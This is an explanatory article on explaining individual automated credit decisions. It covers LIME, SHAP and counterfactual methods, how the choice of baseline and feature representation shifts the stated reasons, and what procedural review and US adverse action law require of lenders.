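# Explaining Individual AI Decisions: What Is Sufficient for Procedural Review

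## What is an explanation of a single AI decision, and what does a procedural review check?

An explanation of a single AI decision is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output for one person or case. Banks, employers, universities and public authorities use such systems to sort applications and award benefits, and in several jurisdictions they owe the people concerned some account of the result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty in the United States to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. In the European Union, the Artificial Intelligence Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to learn what part a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision (Brandes,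 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). Computer scientists have separately developed methods for producing explanations, in a field called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because lawyers and computer scientists use the word "explanation" for partly different things.

The usual example is a refused loan. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant who earns €900 a month, has a stable job and has recently defaulted twice. Suppose a bank's automated system refuses her. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter and colleagues, 2017) lists three things an explanation could help her do, which are to understand the decision, contest it, or change her behaviour so that a later application succeeds. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang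 and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contesting, which aims to get a past decision revoked, from recourse, which is a change she can make to get a different result in future. If the defaults on her file are somebody else's, advice to earn more is no use to her. In the workshops behind *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another remarked that an explanation might equally show a person that she has no reason to appeal.

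Other people will ask about the same refusal. The bank's complaints officer wants to know whether the file was correct, whether the bank followed its own credit policy, and what to write in a letter that the bank can later defend. A regulator looks across all the bank's applicants and wants to know whether the stated reasons are the ones the system used, or whether they mask a protected characteristic such as race. A judge asks whether the bank did what the law requires. The engineers who maintain the model want more technical information. Tajouri and colleagues' version for developers lists each factor's numerical contribution and a measure of the model's overall accuracy, from which the applicant would learn almost nothing. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that no single explanation can serve all these readers.

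### From features to a decision

A model's features are the inputs it uses, such as income, employment, existing debt and credit history. The model combines them into a score. In Tajouri and colleagues' example, the score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the applicant is to fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Other lenders use the opposite scale, where a high score is good. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses this second kind of scale. A function *f* turns the applicant's features *x* into a score *f*(*x*), and the decision changes from refusal to approval once *f*(*x*) reaches the threshold *t*.

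The score and the threshold need separate explanations. If the bank refuses applicants with a risk score above 0.6, it refuses both an applicant who scores 0.61 and one who scores 0.95, though the first narrowly missed approval. The model produces the score, but people at the bank choose the threshold, and explaining the score does not explain that choice. An applicant who learns that her income falls below the required level may reasonably ask who set that level and why they chose it. Tajouri and colleagues add that most of these systems, strictly speaking, only recommend a decision. Where an employee makes the final decision, an explanation of the model covers only part of what happened.

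A local explanation explains one output, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, such as which features generally matter most. The two can differ for a given person. In Górski's example, a model generally gives half its weight to income, but credit history decides one particular case. A bank that sent our applicant the general weights would describe its model accurately but might mislead her about why she was refused.

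Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are simple enough to read directly. One of Tajouri and colleagues' examples is a formula that adds 0.5 for each unit of recent defaults and subtracts 0.2 for each unit of income and 0.3 for each unit of good credit history. Anyone with the formula and the applicant's file can recompute the score and see what went into it. A large neural network cannot be read this way, because it passes the input through many layers of arithmetic that no one can follow by eye. A bank that uses one needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The method typically feeds the model altered versions of the application and measures how the score changes.

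Models that people can read directly have an advantage, but *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that anyone who calls a model "inherently interpretable" must verify that claim like any other. Its example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives different weights to different words of the input. Some researchers took those weights to show directly what the model relied on, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

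### The forms an explanation can take

Four forms recur in practice, and the refused applicant could receive any of them.

- Ranked factors: "The main reasons were your two recent defaults and your low income."
- A counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the decision: "You would have got the loan with a monthly income of €1,200 and no defaults in the past year."
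- A rule: "We refuse applicants who earn less than €1,000 and have more than one recent default."
- Free text: "Your income is modest for a loan of this kind, and your recent defaults point to a higher risk than we accept."

Behind a ranked list there is often a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. The numbers measure distance from a baseline, a comparison case or average. In Tajouri and colleagues' worked example the baseline is 0.4, the model's average score. The two defaults add 0.3, the low income adds 0.2, and the stable job takes off 0.1:

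0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.8

The bank reports the largest items and leaves out the rest, including the job, which counted in her favour.

The forms give different information, even when all are correct. The rule above describes a group of applicants whom the bank always refuses, while the counterfactual describes a single hypothetical applicant whom it would have approved. Someone with two defaults and an income of €1,100 learns nothing certain from either. Ranked factors show an applicant what raised her score relative to the baseline, but not how much she would have to change to get below the threshold.

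Readers also tend to infer more from a counterfactual than it guarantees. Günther and colleagues observe that a person who receives one will assume that exceeding the target is as good as meeting it, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions may be right for a simple model, but with a complicated one, an income of €1,200 could lead to approval and €1,300 to refusal, and the counterfactual would still be correct as stated. The applicant cannot tell from the counterfactual which kind of model was used.

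### What a procedural review checks

A procedural review checks whether a decision-maker reached a decision properly and gave adequate reasons for it, without deciding the case afresh. Judicial review in England and Wales is the standard example. The judiciary's public guide, *Judicial review*, describes it as "a challenge to the way in which a decision has been made". The court does not replace the public body's decision with its own, and the body may make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

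Australian law distinguishes procedural review from deciding the case afresh. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) explains that a merits review looks at the facts, the law and the policy to determine whether the decision was right, while a judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful. In our applicant's case, a merits reviewer would ask whether she should have the loan, and a procedural reviewer would ask whether the bank followed the required steps and gave proper reasons. If the bank did not, she may get only a better letter explaining the refusal. Judicial review in the strict sense applies to public bodies, so it would cover a cut in benefits but not ordinarily a private bank's refusal. When a statute obliges a private lender to give reasons, a regulator or a court can make a comparable check.

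Such a review typically first checks whether the decision-maker gave reasons at all. According to *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the British government's legal guide for its officials, public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but a duty may arise from a statute, an established practice, or the importance of the matter, for example where human rights are at stake. Where a duty exists, the reasons must deal with the actual case. Brandes cites Australia's Acts Interpretation Act, under which a written statement of reasons must set out the findings on the important questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. A letter that said only "you did not meet our lending criteria" would not meet this requirement.

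The reader must also be able to follow the reasons. An English judgment summarised on LexBlog requires them to be "intelligible and adequate", so that the reader can understand the outcome. They must also be useful to someone who disagrees. Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, quotes the High Court's explanation in *Shabir v General Medical Council*, a 2023 case about a doctor's alleged misconduct, that the duty exists so that the losing party knows why they lost and can consider an appeal. A reviewer can do much of the checking on all of these points with only the statement of reasons and the case file.

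### Faithful, plausible, justified

An explanation can be faithful, be plausible or justify a decision, and people confuse these merits in everyday speech. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour in the case in question. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. A justification gives reasons that show a decision to be right or permitted under the applicable rules, whether or not those reasons produced it.

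Jacovi and Goldberg contrast the first two with the example of a separate program that is trained on explanations written by people and then writes explanations for a model's outputs. The program will learn to write explanations that sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers can't judge whether such an explanation is true either, since anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also expect faithfulness to come in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. How to measure faithfulness is a separate technical question.

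Justification belongs to another line of thought. Górski borrows the philosophers' distinction between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it: nobody expects a judgment to report which neurons fired in the judge's head. People on the receiving end seem to want both kinds of account. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that they ask how the system produced an outcome and also why that outcome is right. (Usage varies: Huang and Grote keep "justification" for the case for using a model at all, across everyone it affects.)

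A variation on the loan case pulls the three apart. Keep the applicant and change the model. This one puts her over the threshold almost entirely because of the phone she applied from, since owners of that phone repaid badly in the bank's past data. Her income and her defaults barely move the score, and the model never receives the purpose of the loan. The bank's written policy sets a minimum income of €800, allows one default a year, and excludes loans for certain purposes, hers among them. Four letters are possible:

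| Reason in the letter | True of the model? | Convincing to her? | Ground for refusal under the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You applied from an old model of phone." | Yes | No | No |
| "Your income is too low for this loan." | No | Yes | No |
| "Clause 14(c) excludes purpose code 7." | No | No | Yes |
| "You defaulted twice in the past year, and our policy allows one default." | No | Yes | Yes |

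The last letter is the troublesome one. She defaulted twice, and the policy permits a refusal on that ground. The letter is specific and clear, and it gives her something to dispute if the record is wrong. But if she waits until the defaults no longer count and applies again from the same phone, the model will refuse her again. And if ownership of that phone correlates with ethnic origin, she could not tell from the letter. Shanklin and colleagues warn that a lender could disclose an innocuous reason when the real basis was a protected characteristic. Tajouri and colleagues describe an employer that filters out applicants from outside a wealthy district and says it prefers local people to support the local economy.

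The law requires reasons to be true, and *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* instructs officials who record their reasons to record them accurately. It is hard for a reviewer to check whether they have. Brandes distinguishes three questions: whether a record's answers are specific enough to use, which a reader can judge; whether the record is true of the decision, which requires something outside the record; and whether the decision was right. A reviewer with the fourth letter and the applicant's file could find that reasons were given and that they were specific, intelligible and open to challenge, and still not know that the phone determined the outcome. An explanation can therefore pass a procedural review without describing what the model computed, and there is disagreement about whether a reviewer should demand an explanation that meets the procedural standard or one that describes the computation.

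## How do the standard methods decide which factors mattered?

To tell the phone applicant the truth, the bank would first have to find out what affected her score. If its model is too complicated to read, the bank needs a post-hoc method. The usual ones are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on inputs similar to hers; SHAP, which divides the difference between her score and a comparison score among her features; and counterfactual search, which looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

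They are easiest to follow on a model that anyone can check by hand. Suppose that a bank takes an applicant's income, subtracts twice her debt, both in thousands of euros, and approves her if the result is at least 30:

score = income − 2 × debt

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 20, so the bank refuses her.

### LIME fits a simple model near the applicant

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. It would explain the loan decision as follows.

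1. Make many altered copies of the application, for example one with an income of 43 and a debt of 9, and another with an income of 60 and a debt of 2.
2. Run the model on each copy. These two score 25 and 56.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that the first copy counts for much more than the second.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that reproduces the scores as closely as possible, with errors on the nearest copies counting most.
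5. Report the weights in the fitted model.

A copy *z* of the application *x* gets the weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The fitted model *g* minimises the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all the copies, using at most *K* features.

Because this bank's model is linear, LIME would recover it. Each extra thousand of income adds 1 to the score, and each extra thousand of debt subtracts 2. These weights measure how sensitive the score is to each feature, and they are the same for every applicant, including one who owes nothing. To explain why this applicant fell short, the bank would still have to compare her with someone. The text and image examples in the original LIME paper already include a comparison, because the altered copies have words missing or patches greyed out. A word's weight therefore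 measures the effect of its presence against its absence. Income cannot be absent from a loan application in the same way.

LIME's early successes were in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified messages as being about Christianity or atheism and got 94 percent of its test cases right. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

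The same paper acknowledges that the method fails when the model's behaviour bends sharply even close to the applicant, because no straight line then describes it well. The provider can measure how badly the line fits and report that too. The provider must also decide how close to the applicant counts as near. A small σ describes the applicant's immediate surroundings, and a large one averages over people whom the model may treat quite differently. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, rejected local line-fitting for credit refusals. They objected that a refused applicant and the approved applicant with whom the bank compares her may lie so far apart that a line fitted around one does not describe the model's behaviour around the other.

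### SHAP divides a difference in score

The alternative that Nair and colleagues chose goes back to a problem in game theory. Several players earn a sum of money together, and somebody has to divide it fairly. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as the players and the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score as the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought six existing explanation methods, LIME among them, into one framework on this basis and called the result SHAP. The share of feature *i* is

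φᵢ = Σ over all *S* ⊆ *F*∖{*i*} of [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *F* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The last bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* switches to the applicant's value after the features in *S* have switched. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. A Shapley value is therefore the average effect on the score of switching one feature, across all possible orders.

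Take as the baseline an approved applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 5, who scores 32. Switching income from 42 to 40 lowers the score by 2 and switching debt from 5 to 10 lowers it by 10, whichever comes first. The order begins to matter when features interact. Suppose the bank also deducts 6 points from anyone who earns less than 41 and owes more than 8. If income switches first, it costs 2 points, and debt then costs 10 plus the whole penalty. If debt switches first, it costs 10, and income then costs 2 plus the penalty. Averaging the two orders gives −5 for income and −13 for debt, so each feature bears half of the penalty. (In a credit notice, splitting a joint effect in this way can drop a factor off the list of reasons.)

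Much of SHAP's appeal comes from Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one way of dividing the difference has three properties. The shares add up to the full difference; a feature missing from the input receives nothing; and if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its share does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. But the proof applies only after someone has defined *v*(*S*). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, listed the definitions researchers had used, found that they "give very different results", and concluded that the uniqueness proof was meaningless as a reason for choosing any of them.

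The calculation also takes a lot of computation. The number of groups *S* doubles with each added feature, so six features require 64 evaluations of the model for a single baseline, and twenty require more than a million. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of groups. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's procedures, does this with a weighted fit like LIME's, using weights that make the fitted coefficients equal to Shapley values. If the model is a weighted sum of its features and the features are independent, each feature's share can be calculated directly as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

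Günther and colleagues note that SHAP has become one of the most widely used explanation methods. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Wells Fargo applied for a patent on the version Nair and colleagues developed.

### One refusal, two leading reasons

The shortcut shows how much the contributions depend on the baseline. Suppose the bank's applicants have an average income of 50 and an average debt of 12, while those who were barely approved average 42 and 5. With all applicants as the baseline, the refused applicant's income contributes 1 × (40 − 50) = −10 and her debt contributes −2 × (10 − 12) = +4. With the barely approved applicants as the baseline, her income contributes 1 × (40 − 42) = −2 and her debt contributes −2 × (10 − 5) = −10.

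| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants (50, 12) | 26 | −10 | +4 | 20 |
| Average of those just approved (42, 5) | 32 | −2 | −10 | 20 |

With the first baseline, the bank's letter would give low income as the reason and would not mention debt, which counts in her favour. With the second, it would give debt as the main reason. Both rows use the same model and applicant, and both add up exactly.

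The first row explains why she scored lower than a typical applicant, but the bank would also refuse a typical applicant, who scores 26. The second explains why she scored lower than people who narrowly passed, which is closer to what she wants to know. A lender could defend either choice, since the official interpretation of the American credit rules describes comparisons with both groups among its methods for selecting reasons, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out.

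Neither row shows what would have been enough for her to get the loan. She would score 30 and be approved if she either raised her income to 50 or cut her debt to 5, leaving the other unchanged. The second row gives income a share of only −2, which a reader could easily take to mean that income hardly matters, although a higher income alone would have secured approval.

### Counterfactual search looks for the nearest approval

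A counterfactual explanation supplies this missing information directly. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues gave the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with £45,000, and set out a way to find such statements automatically. The search looks for an altered application *x*′ that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

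where *y*′ is the score to reach and *d* is the distance between the real application and the altered one. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises straying from the facts. The search repeats with larger values of λ until the altered application comes close enough to the target score.

The result depends heavily on how the provider measures distance. The refused applicant needs 10 more points. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest approval is an income of 42 and a debt of 6, a small change to both. If the bank instead adds up the sizes of the changes, cutting debt by 5 is the cheapest option, and her income stays as it is. Wachter and colleagues recommend a third measure, which divides each change by how much that feature typically varies:

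*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, the median distance between people's values and the median value. Suppose this is 12 for income and 3 for debt. An income rise of 10 is a distance of 10/12, or about 0.8, and a debt cut of 5 is a distance of 5/3, or about 1.7, so the search will select the income rise. All three answers reach a score of exactly 30.

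In the original paper, Wachter and colleagues show the same effect on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled distance, the search tended to change the earlier grades, because they cover a narrow range and even a large change in them adds little distance. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, it produced a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. With the recommended measure, it kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

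The experiment also showed that counterfactuals can fail to reveal discrimination. For the two Black students in the sample, the counterfactuals changed race as well as the exam score, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. For the three white students, they changed only the exam score, so a white student who received such an explanation would have no hint that race played any part. Wachter and colleagues conclude that when a counterfactual leaves out a protected characteristic, this is no evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant.

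They also suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since there are usually several ways to get approved and the nearest one may not be the most useful. The search treats every feature as if it could change independently of the others. This suits an applicant checking her file for errors, but the advice may no longer hold once she acts on it.

### Choosing the baseline

Nair and colleagues describe the reference points that a lender using Shapley values could choose. Lenders commonly compare refused applicants with an ideal customer, with every feature at or near its best value. In the loan example, an ideal customer with an income of 100 and no debt would score 100, and the applicant's shares would be −60 for income and −20 for debt. Income now has a much larger share than debt, largely because incomes have more room to vary. The lender could instead use median values, the point just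 inside the approval region that is closest to the applicant, or the closest such point that she could reach by changing only the features within her control. If that point is a debt of 5 at her present income, the method attributes the entire shortfall to debt. Nair and colleagues note that a separate reference for each customer is harder to explain to many people.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the baseline should be near the approval line, because a refusal notice explains why the bank refused an applicant it might have approved, and should show her where she fell short. The argument is persuasive, but it does not settle which of the people near the line to use. Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much this choice matters, using simulated credit records for which they knew every applicant's true risk. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 people drawn at random from those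 who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 in that group whose records most resembled hers. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of refused applicants. When they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, the leading reason changed for only about 7 percent. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the stated reasons more than the model's errors did.

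One case, picked because the change was unusually large, shows how the main reason can depend on the comparison group. The applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of her available credit. The random group was also using 53 percent on average, but only about half of its members had ever been overdue, so her overdue account accounted for the whole shortfall and her use of credit for none of it. Everyone in the similar group had been overdue, but they were using only 27 percent of their credit, so her use of credit became the main reason when she was compared with them.

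After choosing a comparison group, a provider still has to draw a sample from it, and the sample affects the result. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, with a new sample of 100 comparison records each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs, but on two much smaller datasets it stayed the same in about 96 percent of runs. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. Some of the variation may come from how SHAP samples groups of features rather than from the comparison records.

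Using the same sample every time, or replacing it with a small set of typical records, would make every run give the same answer. Hwang and colleagues found that the typical records did make the runs agree, but that the top factors often differed from those computed with the full data. A reviewer who reran the bank's software and got the same reasons would therefore learn little more than that the procedure was repeatable. Fixing the sample also leaves room for abuse. *RelShap* (2026) mentions earlier work showing that a provider can substantially distort SHAP explanations by manipulating the comparison data.

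### Removing a feature when features move together

To calculate *v*(*S*), the provider must choose which values to give the model for the features that have not yet switched. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes the three most popular methods. The baseline method inserts the values of one reference case. The marginal method inserts values from many other people's files and averages the scores. The conditional method does the same, but only with people who match the applicant on the features that have already switched.

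The marginal and conditional methods agree when features are unrelated but can give very different results when they are correlated. Suppose that half the bank's applicants live in the north and earn 40, the other half live in the south and earn 60, and the file records region but the formula ignores it. Ignoring debt, the marginal method assigns −10 to the applicant's income and nothing to her region, because changing the region never changes the score. Under the conditional method, living in the north already implies that she earns 40. If region is switched first, it receives the whole −10 and income receives nothing; if income is switched first, the reverse happens. Averaging the two orders gives −5 for each, so a report could list region as a reason for the refusal even though the model never used it.

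Sundararajan and Najmi found this effect when they trained a model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The finished model ignored seven of them, but the conditional method still gave those seven a share of the result. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature its designers deliberately excluded. But an investigator may want to know that the bank's scores track region even if region isn't in the formula, and the marginal method would hide this. *InstaSHAP* similarly criticizes the baseline and marginal methods for emphasizing the model's algebra too much and the statistical relationships in the data too little.

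Each method also has a practical weakness. The marginal method can create people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and then rely on the model's scores for them. *RelShap* raises this concern about filling in absent features from background data. The conditional method avoids this but requires the provider to know how every group of features varies with every other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these relationships are typically unknown, so the provider has to estimate them, and any errors carry over into the explanation.

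The main difficulty for a reviewer is that both methods are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but suggested simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which in effect gives the marginal method. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the marginal version as widely used. A bank that reports only that it used SHAP has not disclosed whether a feature on its list was an input to the decision.

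### Grouping features and shortening the list

Listing correlated features separately can also hide the main reason for a decision. A credit file may contain several measures of late payment, and if the model uses them all, the method credits each with only part of the effect. Late payment as a whole might be the main reason for a refusal, while every measure of it ranks below income. Lenders therefore often combine related features into one factor, such as "payment history", before they calculate its share.

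Analysts sometimes have little choice but to group features. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a customer's credit limit, her balance and the percentage of the limit she is using as a single block, because the percentage follows from the other two figures and changing one alone would produce an impossible record. Grouping makes the explanation less specific. A large share for the block does not show whether the bank should write that her balance was too high or her limit too low. A lender also cannot get the block's share by running ordinary SHAP on the separate features and adding up the results, since the Shapley value of a group does not generally equal the sum of its members' values.

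Analysts must also choose how to represent each feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a model fixed and changed only how the explanation represented age and race. For one person in American census data, age was the most important feature when the explanation used exact years, and the fifth most important when it used twelve age bands. In other cases age moved by as many as 20 places. This can happen because, in their invented example, a 30-year-old loan applicant is unusually young for the bank's customers but typical when described as "under 50", so her age no longer distinguishes her from the baseline. Merging white and Black people, or white and Asian people, into one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero. Analysts routinely use age bands and merged categories, so a lender could use them to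 hide the role of a protected characteristic in a way that would look innocent to an auditor.

Finally, someone decides how many factors to show. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number in LIME because no reader can make sense of hundreds of weights, but they used a constant and left the question of the right number to future work. A cut-off does little harm when the first few factors are much larger than the rest, but when several are nearly equal, small disturbances determine which of them the applicant sees. The 2026 study of repeated SHAP runs opens with a refused applicant whose three listed factors were the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, and her savings, her checking account and her credit history in another. Because the list leaves out favourable factors, it can also overstate how much each reason explains. In Sudjianto and Burakov's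 case, the late payment added 1.87 units of risk, more than the total gap of 1.76, because other parts of the record offset some of it.

### What a reader can infer from the result

Even when a provider makes all these choices well, the reader may learn less from the explanation than she thinks. Someone who knows that the loan model is a weighted sum can reconstruct it from the first row of the table above. The applicant's income was 10 thousand below average and lowered her score by 10 points, so each thousand of income adds 1 point. Her debt was 2 thousand below average and raised her score by 4 points, so each thousand of debt subtracts 2. The reader can then predict any other applicant's score, but only because she already knew what kind of model it was.

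Günther and colleagues turn this observation into a formal test. They start with all the models the reader considers possible, discard those that would have given the applicant a different score, and then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. If the remaining models could still classify other people in as many different ways as before, the explanation was uninformative. They prove that SHAP fails this test when the model may be a decision tree of any size, and that counterfactuals fail it when the model may be any smooth function. Both methods pass when the reader knows that the model is simple enough, for example a tree with few levels or a function whose score cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

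The result is stronger than the usual complaint that explanation software is unreliable, because it holds even when the provider has calculated everything correctly. But it concerns only what an explanation reveals about how the model treats other cases, including the same applicant with a different income.

As a practical way to supply the missing knowledge, Günther and colleagues separately propose "explanation cards", for which the provider works out where an explanation holds and prints this beside it. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account with at least 100 marks in it. It adds that more savings would do no harm, that her housing makes no difference, and that the advice no longer applies if she opens a checking account and may fail if she changes her job. To write this truthfully, the bank has to check the model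 across the whole range of cases the card covers. If the model is erratic enough, that range may be too small to help her.

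## What must a lender in the United States tell a refused applicant?

A bank in the United States that refused the phone applicant would have to tell her about the phone. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, impose this duty. The duty applies when a lender refuses credit on roughly the terms requested, closes an account or worsens its terms, or declines to raise a credit limit. Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant and must either state its reasons or tell her that she may ask for them.

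Congress wanted these adverse action notices to educate applicants and deter discrimination, and a false reason defeats both purposes. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, according to which applicants would benefit from learning that, for example, a recent job change had counted against them, rather than only that they did not meet a lender's standards. An applicant who knows the specific reason can improve her finances or correct a mistake in her record. Shanklin and colleagues trace the deterrent purpose to the same history, which rests on the theory that lenders who must explain their refusals are less likely to discriminate.

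### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender may not just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or that her score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, adds in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may list only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile".

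By this standard, three of the four letters that the phone applicant might receive are unlawful, and only the odd one about her old phone complies. The letter about her two defaults gives a real ground for refusal under the bank's policy, but the defaults barely moved her score, so they were not a principal reason. American credit law, as written, therefore requires a true account of what the model did, even when the lender has another good justification for the refusal.

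However, the explanation can give very little detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. Similarly, it could write only "model of phone". The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the Bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The comments do not require the lender to disclose how much each factor mattered or how far she was from approval.

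The comments also cover the many refusals that involve more than a model. When an employee judges the application, the reasons must be factors in the record that the employee actually reviewed. When an application goes through both scoring and human review, the reasons must come from the stage at which it failed. If the score falls into a gray band and an employee then refuses the loan, the notice must draw on both stages. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy.

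Under these rules, whether a letter is legal depends on how the bank's system is arranged. Suppose a separate rule automatically refused anyone with two recent defaults, and it had stopped the phone applicant before the model scored her. The letter about her defaults would then be correct. The letter would have the same wording whether the rule or the model refused her, so a reviewer would have to find out which one did.

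### How a lender may select the reasons

The CFPB comments describe two acceptable methods for choosing which reasons to give. Both suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor separately and adds them up. The first method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose she gets 12 points for payment history, where the average is 30, and 8 for length of residence, where the average is 10. Payment history comes first because she falls short by 18 points there and by only 2 on residence. The second method uses the averages of all applicants instead. A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either one's.

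The two methods can disagree, as they did in the earlier loan example over whether income or debt was the main reason. Two banks with identical models could therefore give the same person different reasons and both comply. The "substantially similar" test for newer methods is loose because a lender can choose which of the two methods' results to match.

The comments also assume that each factor has a separate score. In a model where debt matters more when income is low, an applicant has no separate score for debt until the lender divides the joint effect of debt and income between them. The comments don't explain how to do this.

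### The credit score has its own list

A refused applicant may receive a second list of factors under a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. According to the Federal Reserve, a lender that bases a refusal even partly on a credit report must disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores, and the key factors that lowered her score. The lender may list up to four key factors, or five if one is the number of inquiries (requests by lenders to see her credit record).

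The key factors explain the credit score, whereas the principal reasons explain the lender's decision. An applicant's credit score might be low because her credit history is short, but the bank might refuse her because her income is too small for the loan. The CFPB comments state that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons. Telling her that the bank consulted a credit report does not satisfy it either. If the bank refused her because the report showed overdue debts, the notice must name the overdue debts.

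### Complex models and the law in 2026

In Circular 2022-03, issued in 2022, the CFPB confirmed that these duties apply in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. As Blattner and Spiess note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), it also reminded lenders to check the accuracy of any method that explains a model by approximating it, but did not specify how. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB restated that reasons must be specific and accurate.

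The Bureau has since withdrawn both circulars. It revoked nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. But the circulars had only interpreted existing duties, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that the Act and the official comments remained in force. Lenders must still give refused applicants accurate reasons, whether they use a neural network or a scorecard.

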